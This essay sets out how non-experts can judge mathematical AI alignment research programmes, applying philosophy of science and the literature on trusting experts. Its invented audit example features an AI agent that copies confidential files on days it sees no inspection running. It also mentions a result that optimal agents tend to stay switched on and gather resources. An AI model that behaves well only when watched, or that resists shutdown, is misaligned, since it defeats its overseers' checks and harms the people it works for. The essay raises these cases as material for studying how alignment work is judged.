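# How outsiders can evaluate alignment research programmes built on difficult mathematics

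## Why mathematical alignment research is hard for outsiders to judge

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how often it deceives people or cheats on a task, change the training and measure again. A smaller group works mainly with definitions and proofs. They expect that making very capable systems safe will require a mathematical theory of agents, concepts or neural networks, and they are trying to build one. Their work is divided into research programmes (alignment researchers usually call them "agendas"), each a series of theories and projects that share basic assumptions and a plan of work.

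The consultancy Arb Research describes four such programmes in its December 2025 review of technical AI safety. Researchers in agent foundations are looking for exact definitions of agency, optimisation and rational choice, which they hope to use to prove what a safe agent would have to be like. Natural abstractions researchers, of whom John Wentworth is the best known, are developing a theory of how systems form concepts and when one system's concepts translate into another's. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to develop a general mathematics of intelligent agents. It includes infra-Bayesianism, which extends standard decision theory to agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, works on heuristic arguments, which are formal explanations of a neural network's behaviour that would let people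 predict rare and extreme outputs.

Suppose a charitable foundation receives a proposal for mathematical alignment research from four theorists who want £3 million over five years. Most of the proposal is definitions and theorems, and the programme officer who must recommend whether to fund it cannot follow them. She is an outsider, meaning someone who must judge a programme without being able to check its technical work unaided. An expert in another field is often in the same position.

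Real funders face this choice many times over. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. They then helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their "theory of change", the account of how the work would lead to a practical benefit, before expert reviewers and a moderation board read the full proposals. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. New groups also keep forming. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, have started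 a nonprofit, Sequent, because in their view "alignment is not on track".

### Correctness, fit and usefulness

When the officer asks whether the programme is any good, she is asking three questions at once: whether the theorems follow from the definitions (correctness), whether the definitions describe the real systems or problems that the researchers have in mind (fit), and whether success on the programme's own terms would help with the practical goal (usefulness). The answers to these questions can differ widely.

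Suppose a company uses an AI agent for office work and worries that the agent will copy confidential files whenever it expects to get away with it. In a theorist's model of this problem, an auditor inspects the agent's work on any given day with probability p. The agent gains g if it copies the files on a day without an inspection and loses L if it copies them on a day with one. The expected payoff from copying is therefore (1 − p)g − pL, which is negative exactly when p is greater than g/(g + L). So an agent that maximises its expected payoff will never copy the files if inspections are frequent enough. With g = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is one day in ten, and a company that audits one day in five seems to have a comfortable margin.

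Anyone who remembers school mathematics can confirm that the algebra is right. But suppose the auditors' logging software starts up on inspection days and the agent can see it running. The agent behaves well on those days and copies files on the other four days in five, so the auditors record no violations. The proof still contains no mistake, but the theorist assumed that the agent could not tell inspection days from other days. Somebody had to know about the software to find that error.

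The theorist repairs the model. Let s be whatever the agent observes before it acts. Copying is unattractive every day only if the probability of an inspection, given s, exceeds g/(g + L) for every s the agent might observe. This version fits, but to apply it the company needs to know how much the agent values the files, how much it minds getting caught, and what it infers from each thing it sees. If nobody can measure those quantities in a trained neural network, the company has an accurate description of its problem but no better idea of how often to audit. That could change if someone invented a way to measure them, which is one reason the usefulness of such research is so hard to judge in advance.

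Different people are equipped to answer each question. A mathematician can check the proof, but an engineer is better placed to spot the flaw in the first model, and the value of the second depends on what other researchers manage to measure.

### Why the usual checks are weak

In most sciences, experiments test whether a theory fits the world. Mathematical alignment programmes often concern systems more capable than any in existence, and some theorists conclude that experiments have little to offer their work. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, writes that he has never felt the need to run an experiment in years of reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems. He argues that powerful agents do not exist, that building them for a test would be far too dangerous, and that existing models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He cites as precedent the theory of computation,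 which Alan Turing worked out in the 1930s without experiments and before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

A reader who does not work on AI safety objected to Altair's essay that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree and can both be studied, so a theory of agency that implies nothing about either gives little reason to trust it about anything else. The reader also suspected that computation was unusually easy to formalise, and that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Another reader replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments and mathematics have supplied a large share of science's basic concepts. This is a fair defence of theory in general, but it does less to answer the point about humans and current models. That point gets stronger as AI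 systems become more capable, because theorists then have more agents to check their definitions against.

Engineers can also check a design by building it and seeing whether it breaks, but this can be too dangerous in alignment research. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, calls some alignment tasks "unsafe to verify" because testing a solution on a powerful system could cause the disaster the solution was meant to prevent.

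The remaining option is to rely on the judgement of other researchers, but there are few of them to ask. The new Alignment Journal's organisers say the literature is spread across venues that each handle it badly. Traditional journals often lack editors who know the subject, machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in performance, and online forums, where much of the work first appears, rarely provide deep expert review "for anything but the very most popular work". The officer can therefore infer less from a missing publication record than they could in chemistry. Surveys of the field are also limited. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its review, says it lacks specialist knowledge of almost all of them, and concedes that the review mostly covers "legible work on legible problems". Legibility here means how easily people outside a programme can see and check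 what it has achieved.

Alignment Journal's organisers propose to pay reviewers an average of about $3,000 per paper, and they estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. A few careful readings would cost very little compared with a £3 million grant, but few people are able to do them. The journal's editors will judge papers on correctness, insight and value, where value means that a paper should be the best thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Acceptance wouldn't settle the officer's question, because a paper could meet that standard and never make an AI system safer. The journal also has almost no track record yet, since its organisers planned to open submissions to everyone only in October 2026.

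The time this research takes makes it harder to judge. A useful result may arrive after twenty years or not at all, and a plan can go out of date while the theorists are still at work. For example, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had a programme called Safeguarded AI, which sought mathematical guarantees about what AI systems do. ARIA planned to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for this purpose, but called off the selection shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the same abilities anyway. At the same time, ARIA broadened another part of the programme, a toolkit for mathematical assurance. Nobody had refuted a theorem, but events outside the programme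 had made the first part much less useful and the second somewhat more so.

The value of a five-year grant therefore depends partly on how quickly AI advances. *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum question from March 2026, reports an impression that theory cannot now move fast enough if powerful AI comes soon, and asks whether current AI systems could speed it up. The officer would want to know whether that impression is correct and whether current AI systems could help.

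### How theorists gain knowledge without direct tests

Science works largely by modelling, predicting and testing, and engineering by trying things and fixing what fails. Alignment researchers can do all of this with today's AI models, but no experiment has yet confirmed that the results will hold for a much more capable system. So theorists also borrow ways of producing knowledge from other fields, especially theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can compute and how much time and memory they need. Some in the field call these ways of producing knowledge "epistemic strategies" and urge researchers to say which one they are using, because each can go wrong in its own way.

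One strategy is to show that exceptions are rare. Computer scientists long knew that the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems, runs fast in practice but is extremely slow on certain inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the bad inputs are so isolated that a little random noise removes the difficulty. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a similar kind of result about AI. In environments with certain symmetries, for most variants of any given goal, the best way to pursue the goal includes steps such as staying switched on or gathering resources. The theorem covers the whole space of goals, but developers do not pick from that space at random, so a critic can accept the proof and still argue that training tends to produce the exceptions.

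Theorists may also argue from an easier problem to a harder one. Under Goodhart's law, strongly optimising a stand-in for what one wants tends to make the two diverge. Sceptics reply that human values keep changing, so there is no fixed target to miss. A theorist can answer that a fixed target should be easier to hit than a moving one, so if we can't solve the easy case, we can't solve the hard one either. This argument holds only if the moving target really is harder, and people dispute that.

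A theorist may also try to rule out a whole class of arguments. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, with some qualifications, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The thesis predicts almost nothing about which goals AI systems will have. Its purpose is to rebut the argument that a sufficiently clever AI will be benevolent because it understands what people want. Finding some odd goal that no clever system could have does not weaken that rebuttal.

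If the applicants tell the officer which kind of argument they are making, she can ask about its weak spot without following the mathematics, though she may still need help judging the reply.

### Which alignment research is easy to evaluate

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest areas to evaluate are those he calls "number go up", where a measurement either improves or does not. When Anthropic tested in 2026 whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves, it had them work on reducing failures such as deception, in part because public benchmarks already measure success. "Normal science" is harder to evaluate because researchers argue over what an experiment means, but they can usually run another one. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category because people have a good record of agreeing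 on whether a proof is right. "Conceptual research" is the hardest because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy or forecasts of the far future. Einstein's relativity took a large leap of thought, but it is not conceptual in this sense because others could check it against predictions and mathematics.

Carlsmith counts some mathematical alignment papers as conceptual research rather than normal science. His examples include a 2016 attempt by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty (roughly, uncertainty about mathematical facts not yet worked out), and a 2024 attempt by Christiano and colleagues to formalise when a model can be defended against backdoors, or hidden triggers. The classification makes sense because other mathematicians can check whether the proofs are correct, but for now people can only argue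 about fit, meaning whether the formal notion captures what matters for safety. If the officer hears that experts have verified the applicants' theorems, she should become more confident that the theorems are correct, but hardly more confident of anything else.

Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A physicist can evaluate a string theory textbook by reading it, while most other people have to rely on the authors' reputations and the quality of peer review. Outsiders to alignment research likewise depend heavily on judging the process, which requires trusting experts. But alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so an outsider who wants to defer to the best people in the field must first work out who they are.

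A later paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), is more pessimistic. It is mainly about handing alignment research to AI agents, but its central idea also applies to human work. It argues that some alignment tasks are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If the flaws are systematic, several reviewers may agree and all be wrong in the same direction.

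### The costs of the two errors

The officer could mistakenly fund an empty programme or drop a sound one. Leaving aside any harm the programme might do, a grant is worth making when the chance of a useful result, multiplied by what that result would be worth to the foundation, exceeds the cost. If success would be worth £100 million, a £3 million grant breaks even at a 3% chance. So she may reasonably fund a programme she expects to fail, and she can think an idea deserves more work without believing it. But she may be unable to tell a programme with a 1% chance of success, which is not worth £3 million, from one with a 5% chance, which is.

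Funding an empty programme wastes money and several years of people's time. The harm is far greater if somebody relies on the results. The theorem left the company in the invented example worse off, because it made a clean audit record look like proof of good behaviour. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that the same thing could happen on a larger scale, with undetected errors, or sound results that researchers combine badly, producing a convincing safety assessment for a dangerous system. When an ordinary training run fails, as Carlsmith notes, the developers try again, but they might not get the chance after a flawed safety case.

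Dropping a sound programme could mean losing assurance that testing cannot supply. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, argues on the fund's UK AISI page that provable guarantees suit cases where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". A capable system that searches for loopholes may find ones the testers missed, whereas a proof holds for every case its definitions cover. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* argues that work on obscure problems could matter most, because company leaders and policymakers will probably hold a system back while a problem they understand remains open, but may release it with a problem they cannot see. However, work can also be obscure because it has no substance, and this argument doesn't help the officer tell the difference.

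She could also learn more easily from funding an empty programme than from rejecting a sound one. The first mistake would leave the foundation with five years of disappointing reports to review, but a rejected team may disperse and leave no evidence that anyone made a mistake. AISI declined more than nine in ten of the applications to its first round, and unless other funders support them, nobody will find out which would have worked.

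## Tests that philosophers of science apply to research programmes

Philosophers of science have long argued about when it is reasonable to keep working on a theory that the evidence does not yet support. Karl Popper gave the best-known answer in 1934. He held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters can say in advance what observation would prove it wrong, and that they should drop it if someone makes that observation. An outsider could apply the first requirement by asking the researchers what result would make them give up. The second is harder to apply, because scientists who followed it would have abandoned some of the most successful theories in science early on.

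Nicolaus Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the sun in 1543. The theory implies that nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that astronomers could not detect this shift, called stellar parallax, until 1838, long after they had accepted the theory. Earlier instruments could not pick it up because the stars were so far away.

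A theory rarely predicts anything by itself, which is a difficulty for Popper. Nobody can calculate where Mars will be tonight from Newton's laws without also knowing the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies involved. If a theory and these further assumptions together imply an observation that fails to appear, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not show which. The astronomers who kept Copernicus's theory in effect guessed that the false assumption was the one about the distance to the stars, and they were right.

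Popper thought that some untestable work was indispensable to science. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (Maxwell, 2005) quotes him on these "metaphysical research programmes", which he likened to myths or dreams and whose claims he did not count as scientific knowledge. A mathematical theory of agents with no testable consequences might be valuable in this way, but a funder could not use falsifiability to choose between two such programmes.

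### Lakatos's research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a test that the best science could pass. He argued that people should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than a single theory. The theories in a programme share a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up. In Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number of planets and their masses, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, members must change the belt rather than the core, a rule Lakatos called the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a set of hints about how to improve the belt. For example, a Newtonian who sees a planet stray from its calculated path would first look for an unseen body pulling on it.

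The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's laws by proposing unseen matter to explain a planet's unexpected motion. In 1846 he explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that another planet lay beyond it, and he calculated where that planet must be. Observers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. In 1859 he proposed that unseen matter close to the sun was causing a slow drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet there, which they named Vulcan, but it does not exist. Albert Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with a different theory of gravity. An outsider who saw only Le Verrier's reasoning could not have told which proposal would succeed, but both gave astronomers somewhere to look.

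Lakatos called a research programme theoretically progressive if each new theory in it predicts something that its predecessors and rivals did not, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and one that does not is degenerating. By this standard, a programme can make progress even if every theory in it is eventually refuted. A programme can be more or less progressive, and the verdict on it can change over time. Lakatos's students and colleagues applied the scheme to many episodes in the history of physics and economics.

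Lakatos's favourite example of a novel prediction was the return of Halley's comet. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), a radio talk, describes how Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out that a comet was moving in a long ellipse and would come back. Most people then regarded comets as warnings from God, and Kepler had thought that they travelled in straight lines, so nobody outside Newton's programme had much reason to expect this one again. Halley had seen it in 1682, and it reappeared at the end of 1758, after he and Newton had died. Lakatos exaggerates when he says that Halley calculated the return "to the minute". Halley gave only an approximate date, and Alexis Clairaut, who refined the calculation in 1758 to allow for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, was still about a month off on the date of the comet's closest approach to the sun. The prediction impressed people even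 though it was inexact, because it was risky and was made before the comet returned.

Lakatos used Marxism as his example of after-the-fact repair. Marxists had predicted that workers under capitalism would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. They explained the later rise in living standards with a theory of imperialism, and they also found explanations for the revolution in backward Russia and the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. Lakatos complained that each explanation came after the event and led to no successful new prediction. He was not a neutral judge, since he had worked for Hungary's Stalinist regime before it imprisoned him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he wanted a criterion that would exclude Soviet Marxism from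 science. But anyone can apply his test by comparing the date of a prediction with the date of the event.

Astronomers had known about Mercury's drift for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it, so by Lakatos's original definition it was not a novel fact and did not count in relativity's favour. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts as novel if the theorists did not devise the programme's core to explain it and no rival programme predicts it. Einstein had developed his theory to solve other problems, and the right figure for Mercury followed from it. The amendment makes the test fairer but harder for outsiders to use, because they can't always rely on dates and may have to find out what the theorists were trying to explain when they chose their assumptions.

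Members of a programme also have some freedom to decide what belongs to the core. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) apply Lakatos's scheme to their own field, which uses artificial neural networks to model the brain. Small changes to an image can fool these networks but not people, and some critics take this as a refutation. Doerig and colleagues put the individual networks in the belt and the general approach in the core, treat the failure as a guide to better models, and conclude that the programme is "highly progressive". They may well be right, but it is hard to imagine an experiment that would threaten such a broad core, so its survival is no evidence in its favour. The case for the programme has to rest on the new predictions it has got right.

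### How long to wait

Lakatos did not think anyone could reach these verdicts quickly, because science offers no "instant rationality". He said that people should treat new programmes leniently, since they may take decades to become empirically progressive. Degenerating programmes also sometimes recover. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend pointed out that this leaves the test with little force. If a programme that has predicted nothing for ten years may still succeed, its supporters can always argue for waiting a bit longer.

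Feyerabend turned the objection into a dilemma. If funders use the test to cut off degenerating programmes, they will destroy some that would have recovered. Lakatos had accused Popper of the same kind of mistake. But if nobody may act on the test, it forbids nothing. Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to appraise programmes, not advice to scientists or funders. He said people could stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures and kept the record public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, extending one of Feyerabend's analogies, compares this position to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them, and describes the problem as still open.

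A research programme judged to be degenerating can later recover, as an example from Lakatos's own circle shows. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with the attempt to explain them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence from fourteen countries that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next, which genetic differences could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

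The officer can avoid part of the dilemma because she is deciding how to spend a budget. Five years would be an arbitrary limit for declaring a theory dead, but it is a sensible length for a grant, and a foundation can stop funding a programme without declaring it refuted. She can also hold the theorists to Lakatos's rule of honesty by asking for a public record of what they expected and what happened. The dilemma returns if every funder adopts the same limit, because the programme would then end whether or not it deserved to. This is a real risk in a field with few funders.

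Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that Lakatos's scheme lacks a category. Some programmes make no empirical progress because nobody is able to test them, and Branahl thinks it wrong to call these degenerating. One of his main examples is the search for particles beyond the standard model of particle physics. Today's colliders reach energies of roughly 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a planned successor might reach 10⁵ in some forty years, and certain proposed particles would appear only near 10¹⁵. Physicists may already have the right theory and be unable to confirm it for centuries. Branahl calls such a programme stagnant, meaning that there is at present no basis for judging it either way. It must meet four criteria:

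1. Pure theorising: its members recognise that they have gone too long without empirical results to call the programme progressive.
2. Singularity: no rival programme is doing better. Several stagnant programmes may exist side by side if the same obstacle blocks them all.
3. Benign epistemic limits: the obstacle lies outside the programme, for example in the limits of technology, money or human intellect. False predictions, faulty methods and badly posed problems do not qualify.
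4. Scientific value: the theoretical work is too important to abandon, as shown by continued funding, social support and a new generation of researchers.

Branahl relies on each discipline's rough sense of how long is too long. He does not claim to have found the time limit that Feyerabend said was missing, and admits that "Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins". This does not solve the problem in a small field, where the people who have that rough sense are largely the people whose work is in question.

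Branahl intends the criteria to stop scientists from using the new category to keep a degenerating programme alive. They would exclude a stalled programme if a rival succeeded or a run of its predictions failed. However, the third criterion requires knowledge that an outsider lacks. To show that only an external barrier is holding a programme back, someone must first show that its problem is well posed and its core is sound. Branahl himself is unsure that all the puzzles in his particle physics example are real problems. The fourth criterion is a poor guide for a funder, since a foundation could make a programme look more valuable by paying for it. It is also unclear what anyone should do after the diagnosis. Branahl wants it to encourage researchers to carry on, but he suggests that governments might use it as a reason to delay a $20 billion collider.

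The "stagnant" category is most useful when supporters of a stalled programme have to name the barrier. A particle physicist can state the energy, in GeV, that an experiment would need to reach. Altair argues that experiments cannot help agent foundations because powerful agents do not exist. This is also a barrier, but Altair gives no figure for it, and AI developers are lowering it every year. The officer could ask what a system would have to be able to do before the theory could be tested on it, and write down the answer. If developers build such a system and the theorists then name a higher threshold, the case for calling the programme stagnant rather than degenerating is weaker. Agent foundations might also fail the second criterion, since experimental alignment research is a rival that does produce results. Its defenders would have to argue that the two address different questions.

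### Deciding what deserves more work

Lakatos's reply to Feyerabend gave funders no advice. In 1977, the American philosopher Larry Laudan addressed this gap by distinguishing accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* traces today's debate about which research is worth pursuing to this distinction.

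Laudan measured the progress of a body of theory by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solved, and subtracted for the anomalies and conceptual problems it generated. A conceptual problem may be internal, such as a contradiction or a vague central term, or it may be a conflict with another well-supported belief. Newton's critics objected that he could not explain how one body pulls another across empty space, and Laudan would count this as a defect even though it affected no prediction. Laudan's approach suits mathematical programmes better than Lakatos's does, because a theorist can make progress without predicting anything, for example by removing a contradiction from the standard account of rational choice.

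Laudan held that people should accept the theories with the best overall record but may reasonably pursue those that are improving fastest. Suppose one approach has solved forty problems and solves one more each year, while a newer approach has solved five and solves three more each year, all of similar importance. It makes sense to rely on the older approach and work on the newer one. But these figures depend on who decides what counts as a problem and how much each one matters, and a programme in its first year has no rate of progress to measure.

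Later philosophers have looked for signs of promise that appear sooner. *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit* (Šešelja and Straßer, 2014) proposes judging a young theory by its consistency, its explanatory power, its inferential density (roughly, how closely its claims support one another) and its programmatic character (whether it offers a way to develop the theory further). Šešelja and Straßer call this quality "potential coherence", since a young theory will usually have gaps. The officer could look for a plan of development in the proposal without following any of the proofs.

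Fleisher counts testability among the features that make a theory promising in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022). *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2023) adds reasons to pursue a theory that come from the state of the field. Researchers may learn more as a group by dividing their efforts among several theories, so it can be rational for some of them to pursue one that is probably false. Fleisher's example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who worked on the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when most of the evidence, and the scientific consensus, favoured another explanation. They turned out to be right. This argument gives a funder a reason to support some unpopular work, but no reason to choose one unpopular programme over another.

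In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) compare an idea's likely benefits with its costs, much as the officer did when she worked out her break-even chance of success. They describe the benefits in terms of virtues such as explanatory power and coherence, and leave the weighing to "scientifically competent evaluators". Jamie Shaw is more sceptical, and has used an argument inspired by Feyerabend to question whether there can be even minimal criteria for which ideas are worth pursuing. The officer can use this literature to list what to ask an expert about, but she would still have to find one.

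### Novel predictions from definitions and theorems

Theorists can work for years on definitions and proofs without predicting an observation, so Lakatos's standard does not apply to them as it stands. He offered some help with this problem in two studies of mathematical work.

The first, *Proofs and Refutations*, follows the history of a formula about solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. A defender could restrict the formula to "normal" solids, meaning those without holes. That keeps the theorem true but makes it cover less, and if he does the same for every new counterexample, he will end up with a theorem about the solids that satisfy the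 formula. The restriction also excludes some solids that do satisfy the formula. A cube with a square hole drilled through it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, which gives 2.

A better response is to look for a rule that covers all these cases, such as V − E + F = 2 − 2g + r, where g is the number of tunnels through the solid and r is the number of ring-shaped faces. The picture frame has one tunnel and no ring-shaped faces, which gives 0. The drilled cube has one tunnel and two ring-shaped faces, which gives 2. The rule explains why the original formula fails for one solid with a hole and works for another, and anyone can try it on further examples. Alignment theorists face the same choice when a critic finds a case in which their definition of an agent gives an absurd answer. They can add a condition that excludes the case, or look for a definition that handles it and other cases too.

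Lakatos's other study concerned Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a logic that would measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. Carnap was a careful thinker, and Popper's attempts to refute him failed. But his work on this problem led to subproblems, and those led to more, until the project had become a series of technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Because he solved some of these subproblems, the programme looked busy and successful to its members. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift. In extreme cases, researchers end up working only on problems they created themselves. Lakatos did not object to changing problems if the new one was more interesting.

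Mathematical programmes can still produce results like the return of Halley's comet, most closely by predicting the result of an experiment. Suppose theorists prove that any network meeting certain conditions will develop a particular internal structure, and publish this before anyone has looked for it. If experimenters then find the structure in trained networks, and other researchers had no reason to expect it, the officer has evidence that the theory fits those networks. If the structure is missing and the proof is correct, the networks do not meet the conditions, and the theorists have to say which condition failed and what they now expect.

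Theorists may also use their formalism to solve a problem they did not build it to solve. This counts for the reason Zahar gave, which is that they could not have adjusted their definitions to produce the answer. For example, a definition devised for a puzzle about rational choice might settle an old question in statistics. The officer should find out who asked the question and when. The solution is impressive if statisticians had tried to answer the question and failed, but if the question first appeared in the programme's own previous paper, the theorists may be following Carnap's path. Even an impressive solution is only indirect evidence about AI, because a formalism can be useful in statistics and still describe neural networks badly.

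Third, the theorists might use their formalism to correct a published result from outside the programme. An outsider can often verify this easily, since the people who made the mistake may admit it and have no motive to flatter the programme. However, a good mathematician can find an error without the formalism, so the outsider would also need to know whether the formalism led to the discovery.

All three achievements are at best evidence of fit, not of usefulness. Richard Dawid has argued, mainly about string theory, that non-empirical arguments can also support a theory, but philosophers disagree about this.

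### Norms for alignment research

Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of achievements and methods they take for granted, and that rival schools dispute the fundamentals before the first paradigm emerges. This is a fair description of alignment research, but it is a poor excuse for a lack of results, because Kuhn's account gives no way to tell which early schools will succeed. Lakatos thought that sciences normally contain several competing programmes. If he was right, outsiders can reasonably ask each alignment programme for new predictions without waiting for a paradigm.

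In her online sequence *Thoughts in the Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann asks what should count as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the sequence as conceptual groundwork that does not set norms, and proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses and plans before starting, report failures as well as successes, match the strength of each claim to its support, and have at least one independent and hostile team test any major safety claim. The other principles cover maintaining data and models, organising attempts to break results, recording uncertainty, and clearly labelling speculation.

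Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is very small, so the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. All ten papers, and the eight in a separate trial of the scoring system, came from experimental areas such as safety testing and interpretability, so it is unclear how well the code would work for mathematical programmes.

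The code places early conceptual work in the lowest of four tiers, where theorists need only label their conjectures, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. The full requirements apply when someone uses a claim to justify deploying a system or to make a governance decision. This is lenient towards young programmes, as Lakatos recommended, but it would give the officer very little to check during the five years of her grant. Navaie also lists formal proofs among the kinds of support that can justify a strong claim. If the claim is about a real AI system, a proof would still leave open whether the mathematics fits that system.

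Preregistration could help outsiders more than the code's lowest tier requires. Theorists could publish a dated statement naming an outside problem they expect to solve, an experimental result they expect to see, and a counterexample that would make them abandon a central definition, even though they cannot register a proof before finding it. Three years later, the officer could compare the statement with what happened and see for herself whether the theorists had changed their expectations after the event. She might still need help to tell an important success from a trivial one.

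Navaie also suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. On a £3 million grant that would be £150,000 to £300,000, enough for dozens of careful readings at the Alignment Journal's proposed rate.

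## How a non-expert can judge experts

With most of the tests that philosophers of science offer, the officer still needs advice from someone who can follow the mathematics. People often rely on experts in this way. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car's carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that such beliefs can be rational. If a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, and a patient has good reasons to think so, the patient has good reason to accept it, even if he could never understand how the doctor reached it.

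Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment in which researchers examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of interest. The paper had 99 authors, and many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it.

Hardwig thinks a layperson who asks the right questions will catch only the more obvious quacks. To do better, the layperson has to ask other experts. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should, in his view, suspend belief or admit to choosing on non-rational grounds. The officer cannot postpone her decision for long, because letting the proposal lapse amounts to rejecting it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disputes Hardwig's claim that people who rely on experts have no evidence for what they believe. If Almassi is right, a good adviser's opinion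 is evidence, and the officer can ask how strong it is.

### Five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, other people's appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

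A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true, but may be able to tell whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one always has a reply and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that someone is a practised debater. Written exchanges, such as the replies to Altair's essay on agent foundations, are safer because the novice can take time over them.

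Appraisals include references, prizes and degrees. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, since examiners award a doctorate to people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in mathematics is therefore good evidence that someone can write a correct proof, but much weaker evidence that their definitions describe neural networks, because mathematics examiners do not test that. A funder can also commission its own appraisal, as Open Philanthropy did when it hired academics to review papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

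An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to find out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about biases that a whole research community shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to outsiders to attract funding. In mathematical alignment research, most of the people who can judge a programme either work on it or compete with it for grants. The officer should give extra weight to an adviser whose opinion goes against their own interests, such as a rival who thinks the work is good.

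Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something that other people don't. Once novices have identified a few experts in this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train and recommend. Alignment theorists have little track record of this kind, because most of their claims are about systems that nobody has built.

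*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* presents the gloomier view that philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem. The officer still has to decide about the grant, but if she takes this view seriously, she will spend less time studying the applicants' manner and more of her budget on independent readings of their work.

### When numbers count

Ten endorsements sound much better than one. Goldman uses probability theory to show that they may be worth no more.

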